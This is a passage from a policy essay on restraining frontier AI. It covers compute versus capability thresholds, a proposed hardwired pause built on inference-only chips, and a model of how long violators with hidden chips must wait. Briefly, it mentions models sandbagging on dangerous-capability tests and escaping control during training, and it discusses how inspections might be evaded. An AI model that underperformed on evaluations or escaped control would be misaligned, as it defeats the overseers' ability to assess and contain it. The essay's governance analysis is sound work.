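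Biology also provides the worst precedent. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments began to understand its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. This delay counts against the hope that intelligence agencies would soon notice a large secret research effort. The case also supports the MIRI draft's emphasis on asylum for informants, since a single defector revealed what other methods had missed.

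Some research would therefore continue despite the limits, but even an imperfect ban could help. Most researchers obey the law, want to publish and depend on salaries, so a ban on funding and publication would probably stop much of the work without any surveillance. If the ban reduced yearly algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold, the limit on unmonitored clusters would take almost seven years to fall from 16 H100s to one, instead of two and a half.

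### Limits based on tested capability

Some of these difficulties arise because governments use FLOP as a stand-in for what a model can do. They could instead act when a model passes a test for a dangerous ability, such as doing AI research without help or copying itself to other computers. Better algorithms would not weaken such a rule, because it would apply to any model that passed the test, however little compute its developer had used. It would also exempt harmless models, even those that took 10^25 FLOP to train. Lifland calls similar schemes conditional pacing, because a company would have to slow down only while its models or safeguards failed to meet a set condition.

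Barnett and colleagues rate capability thresholds as harder to put into practice than compute thresholds. Experts would first have to agree on which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. A test can miss an ability that appears only after further post-training or with more time to reason, and a model might do badly on purpose. Developers can also test only what they have already trained, so the result may come too late if someone steals the model or it escapes control during training.

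The two kinds of limit work better together. Officials can use a FLOP threshold to choose which projects to inspect, then use test results to decide what to do next. The MIRI draft already contains much of this. Its technical body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. Officials would also learn from these tests how fast methods were improving, and could lower the limits to match instead of following a schedule guessed years earlier. If models trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP did as well as those trained with 10^24 a year before, officials should lower the ban's threshold to about a third of its previous level.

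These tests would cover only the models that developers submit. A violator with hidden chips would submit none, and might use a method that lawful developers were not allowed to try. Officials who relied on the tests could therefore underestimate what a small cluster can do.

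## How the three threats add up

A violator with few chips can wait for algorithms good enough to make up for the shortage, unless it hides enough chips that it doesn't need to wait. How long a limit on compute delays a dangerous capability therefore depends on both the number of hidden chips and the pace of research.

### A simple model of the delay

The following model is the author's own illustration and comes from no published source. Suppose someone has N hidden H100s, which at half utilisation perform N × 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP a year. The forbidden capability takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and each year the compute it needs falls by a factor of g. The violator waits until a one-year training run is enough:

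**waiting time in years = ln(10^27 ÷ (N × 3.1 × 10^22)) ÷ ln g**

The first logarithm measures how far the hidden chips fall short today. Dividing it by ln g gives how many years better methods need to close the gap. The table uses three values of g: the threefold rate that the MIRI draft assumes, the sixfold rate estimated from benchmark scores, and Scher's median of 16-fold for matching an existing capability.

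| Hidden H100s | Wait if g = 3 | Wait if g = 6 | Wait if g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.9 years | 4.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 120 | 5.1 years | 3.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 10,000 | 1.1 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |

The training run then takes another year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A violator with that much hardware would not have to wait. If the chips were all in one place, they could finish the run in about 18 days with today's algorithms.

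Finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips adds the same delay whatever the size of the stock. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the delay is 2.1 years, whether inspectors cut the stock from 10,000 chips to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 100. If algorithms improve 16-fold a year, it is ten months. Slower progress lengthens every wait by the same factor. If research limits cut g from 3 to 1.5, each wait in the first column would be 2.7 times as long, and a violator with 1,000 chips would wait 8.6 years.

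Hidden clusters below a certain size hardly matter. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a lawful run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would reach the forbidden capability in 6.3 years, before the violator with 16 chips could begin. About 32 H100s take a year to perform 10^24 FLOP. Searching for smaller clusters gains little unless officials also lower the limit or stop lawful runs that look dangerous.

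### What the model leaves out

The estimated waits are too short because the model leaves out several obstacles. Chips fail, and if a tenth of the hidden stock broke every year without replacement, the wait for 1,000 chips at threefold progress would rise from 3.2 years to 3.5. The model also assumes that the violator has skilled staff, good training data and enough electricity, any of which may be harder to get than the chips. It assumes that one owner holds all the chips, whereas smuggled chips are spread among many owners. The waits for 16 chips are the least reliable, because small runs may gain less from new methods and 16 chips have too little memory to train a very large model.

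Other factors left out of this estimate would help the violator. Someone who starts from a released model needs less compute, and smugglers may keep delivering chips. If the hidden stock of chips doubled every year, threefold annual algorithmic progress would shorten the wait as much as sixfold annual progress would with a fixed stock.

The cap could also lower g, but nobody knows by how much, so a government can't count on longer waits than the table shows.

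### How long rivals would keep to a pause

If two rival powers freeze their most advanced AI together, the pause can collapse before anyone trains a forbidden model. One government only has to conclude that it could no longer react in time if the other cheated. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates when that might happen.

In Gan's example, two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. This is because 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first comes from the leader's discoveries, and it gets less from them as it closes the gap. The leader would have those 12 months to notice and respond. But both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause, so after a two-year pause the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.

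A shorter response time requires more monitoring, until its cost exceeds what one of the countries gains from the pause. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. If each country also did safety research that the other could verify, the agreement would last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would prevent it from starting.

Gan chose the growth rates and the value of the pause to each country for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. They still raise a problem for Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause for five years. Gan's agreement lasts only a little more than half that long, even when monitoring costs half as much. Because the agreement in Gan's model breaks down as compute grows, it should last longer if it also stops the supply of chips that can train new AI systems.

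### The hardwired pause

More than two dozen researchers proposed something close to this in a working paper in early October 2026. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. They call it a hardwired pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. The pause might last ten years.

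Running a model uses only some of the operations that training uses. Training also requires a chip to work out how each parameter should change, and then change it. An inference-only chip restricts those extra operations, and its designers could also make it run only models that regulators had approved. The most extreme version has one approved model built permanently into the circuits. TrendForce (2026) reports that vendors such as Taalas already store a model's parameters in read-only memory, which saves a lot of power. Few customers want a chip that can run only one model when better models appear every few months. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in an article published by Mint that a pause would remove this drawback.

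Owners would replace their old chips as the new ones became available. Until then, inspectors would register the old chips and verify that nobody was training on them. States could also set up scientific preserves, where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared and open work.

The plan relies on the concentration of chipmaking. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (the Spanish version of their article) that one extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. The essay *AI breakout time* adds that a $400 million purchase is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. China can already make the older kind of lithography machine, but Fithian says it still has to import other components.

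A hardwired pause also partly addresses a worry that Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* described in 2023, that chips would keep improving during a pause and AI would leap forward when it ended. Without new chips capable of training AI, that leap should be smaller. But the factories would still be running and could go back to making such chips, and researchers might have developed better methods in the meantime.

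### Could it last ten years?

Eichengreen and his co-authors say that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. The illustrative model can be used to test this, because its figure of 10^27 FLOP is close to the compute used to train the best current AI model. According to Fithian, OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If those chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at half utilisation, they performed at least 1 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

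The table shows how fast algorithms could improve each year without bringing the wait below five or ten years.

| Hidden H100s | Fastest progress for a five-year wait | Fastest progress for a ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.6× | 2.1× |
| 120 | 3.1× | 1.75× |
| 1,000 | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| 10,000 | 1.3× | 1.1× |

A ten-year pause looks unlikely at historical rates of algorithmic progress. With 1,000 hidden chips, it would require progress slower than the lowest published estimate, 1.57-fold a year. If a tenth of those chips failed every year and were not replaced, 1.57-fold would be just slow enough. After ten years of threefold annual progress, a single H100 could do the work of 10^27 of today's FLOP in about 200 days, although a model that large would not fit in its memory. A five-year pause is much more plausible if inspectors find nearly all the chips.

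Eichengreen and his co-authors want to prevent models well beyond Astra, not copies of it, so they have more time. If the dangerous capability needed 10^28 FLOP today, every wait would be 2.1 years longer at threefold annual progress. But for 1,000 hidden chips to take ten years at that rate, the capability would have to need 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP today, about 1,800 times the figure in the model. It may need that much compute, but nobody knows.

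The pause would probably slow research more than an ordinary cap would, because it would eventually take away most of the chips companies use for experiments. If large experiments are the bottleneck, progress could drop to 1.5-fold or less, and ten years would become plausible. If they aren't, a few hidden machines could keep the research going.

Fithian is right that cheating on the scale of Astra would be very hard to hide today. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same work would take about 11,000 chips after two years and 1,200 after four. The first figure is already close to the smallest number of chips that satellites can reliably detect.

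### The old chips

The first years would be the most dangerous, because data centres would still be full of chips that can train models. Inspectors would have to rely on rules about how owners use those chips. As a stopgap, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers. Enforcing this rule would require a way to tell whether a chip is running a model or training one.

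*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out what would convince its author that such checks slow training substantially. At least one of three conditions would have to hold:

- Operators can prove that declared work accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computation, or of the memory.
- Inspectors erase the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a training run cannot build on its own results.
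- Inspectors repeat enough of the declared work to cut the capacity for smuggling data out in a model's answers to less than 0.01 per cent.

The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels. Fithian also says the tools need more development. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the advisory firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira that the United States could not yet verify with confidence that China had stopped, and that a treaty was a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it.

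Inspectors would also need a nearly complete list of chips, as Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge. Fithian expects tax records to help, since a business that buys $10 million worth of computers declares them to reduce its tax bill. Those records should work well for finding honest firms' chips, but much less well for finding smuggled ones.

After the phase-out, inspectors' work would be much simpler. Having a large group of working training-capable chips outside a preserve would break the rules, so inspectors would not need to know what the chips were doing. A state that left the agreement would also be less dangerous, because the inference-only chips in its declared data centres would be nearly useless for a forbidden training run.

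### What inference-only chips could still do

Running models can contribute to training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes computation that improves a model's answers to customers from computation that developers use within a training programme. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts its parameters to favour the successful ones. If the attempts took nine-tenths of a run's computation, and a violator could make them on legal chips, the hidden chips would need to do only the remaining tenth. With threefold algorithmic progress each year, this would bring the forbidden capability 2.1 years closer.

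Chips with one model built in would make this much harder, because they could not run the new model as it changed. Chips that accept only approved models would have the same effect, as long as no one bypassed their checks. Neither kind would prevent distillation from an approved model.

The legal chips could also speed up research. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. They would still need training-capable hardware to test some of their ideas, but many past improvements needed very little of it. Over ten years, a hardwired pause could therefore supply a growing amount of AI labour for the research that would undermine it. If a built-in model refused such work, nobody could retrain it to comply, but older open-weight models could still do the work on hidden chips, so it matters how capable those models were when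 the pause began.

### Measures that help one another

Chip controls and research limits cause a longer delay together than the sum of their separate effects. In the model, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a violator with 1,000 chips waits 3.2 years for them to make up for its shortage of chips. Finding 90 per cent of the chips adds 2.1 years to the wait, and slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year adds 5.4. Doing both adds 11.1 years, because losing the same share of chips delays the violator longer when algorithms improve slowly. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

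Tracking new chips also makes the search for old ones more worthwhile. Inspectors who find 1,000 chips have gained little if smugglers deliver another 1,000 the next year. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed.

Failures can also reinforce one another. Barnett maps 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and several form loops. Governments that suspect a rival of hiding chips are more likely to refuse inspections themselves, and each refusal makes the remaining chips harder to track. Barnett considers a refusal much easier to reverse than algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model. That is a reason to act early on research and open releases, even if chips seem the easier target.

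### Measures that get in each other's way

Export controls and tight tracking encourage states to make their own chips. Fithian says that China has come closest to building a complete supply chain because other countries shut it out of theirs. In Gan's model, though, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Holding back China's compute therefore makes an agreement easier to police for a few years, but it also encourages China to build factories that outsiders could not shut down later. The hardwired pause depends on China's cooperation, and the paper on it covers only the case in which each power wants to stop if it can verify that the other has.

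Algorithmic progress also makes controls more of a burden. CNAS (2024) points out that controls meant to deny a given capability must keep widening as algorithms improve. Each extension covers more ordinary customers and gives them a reason to oppose the controls or buy elsewhere. Limits on research would reduce the need to widen the controls, but researchers would oppose those limits.

Openness creates a similar difficulty. Scientific preserves would reassure other countries, but publishing better training methods from them would help violators. Even work on inspection could help violators, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that it could serve as "a guide for evaders".

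The hardwired pause would also protect the companies that own the approved models from new competitors. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. Other countries would have to rent or buy from these companies for ten years, which would give them another reason to stay outside the rules.

Finally, talk of a ban can increase the number of chips that escape it. Barnett expects states may stockpile hardware if they see a ban coming, and a phase-out that takes years to negotiate would give them plenty of time. In the model, doubling the hidden stock shortens the wait by about seven and a half months if algorithmic progress is threefold a year. Governments could reduce stockpiling by registering chips before they announce any limit on training. The American tracking bill might start such a register for exported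 chips, but it would not cover chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers.
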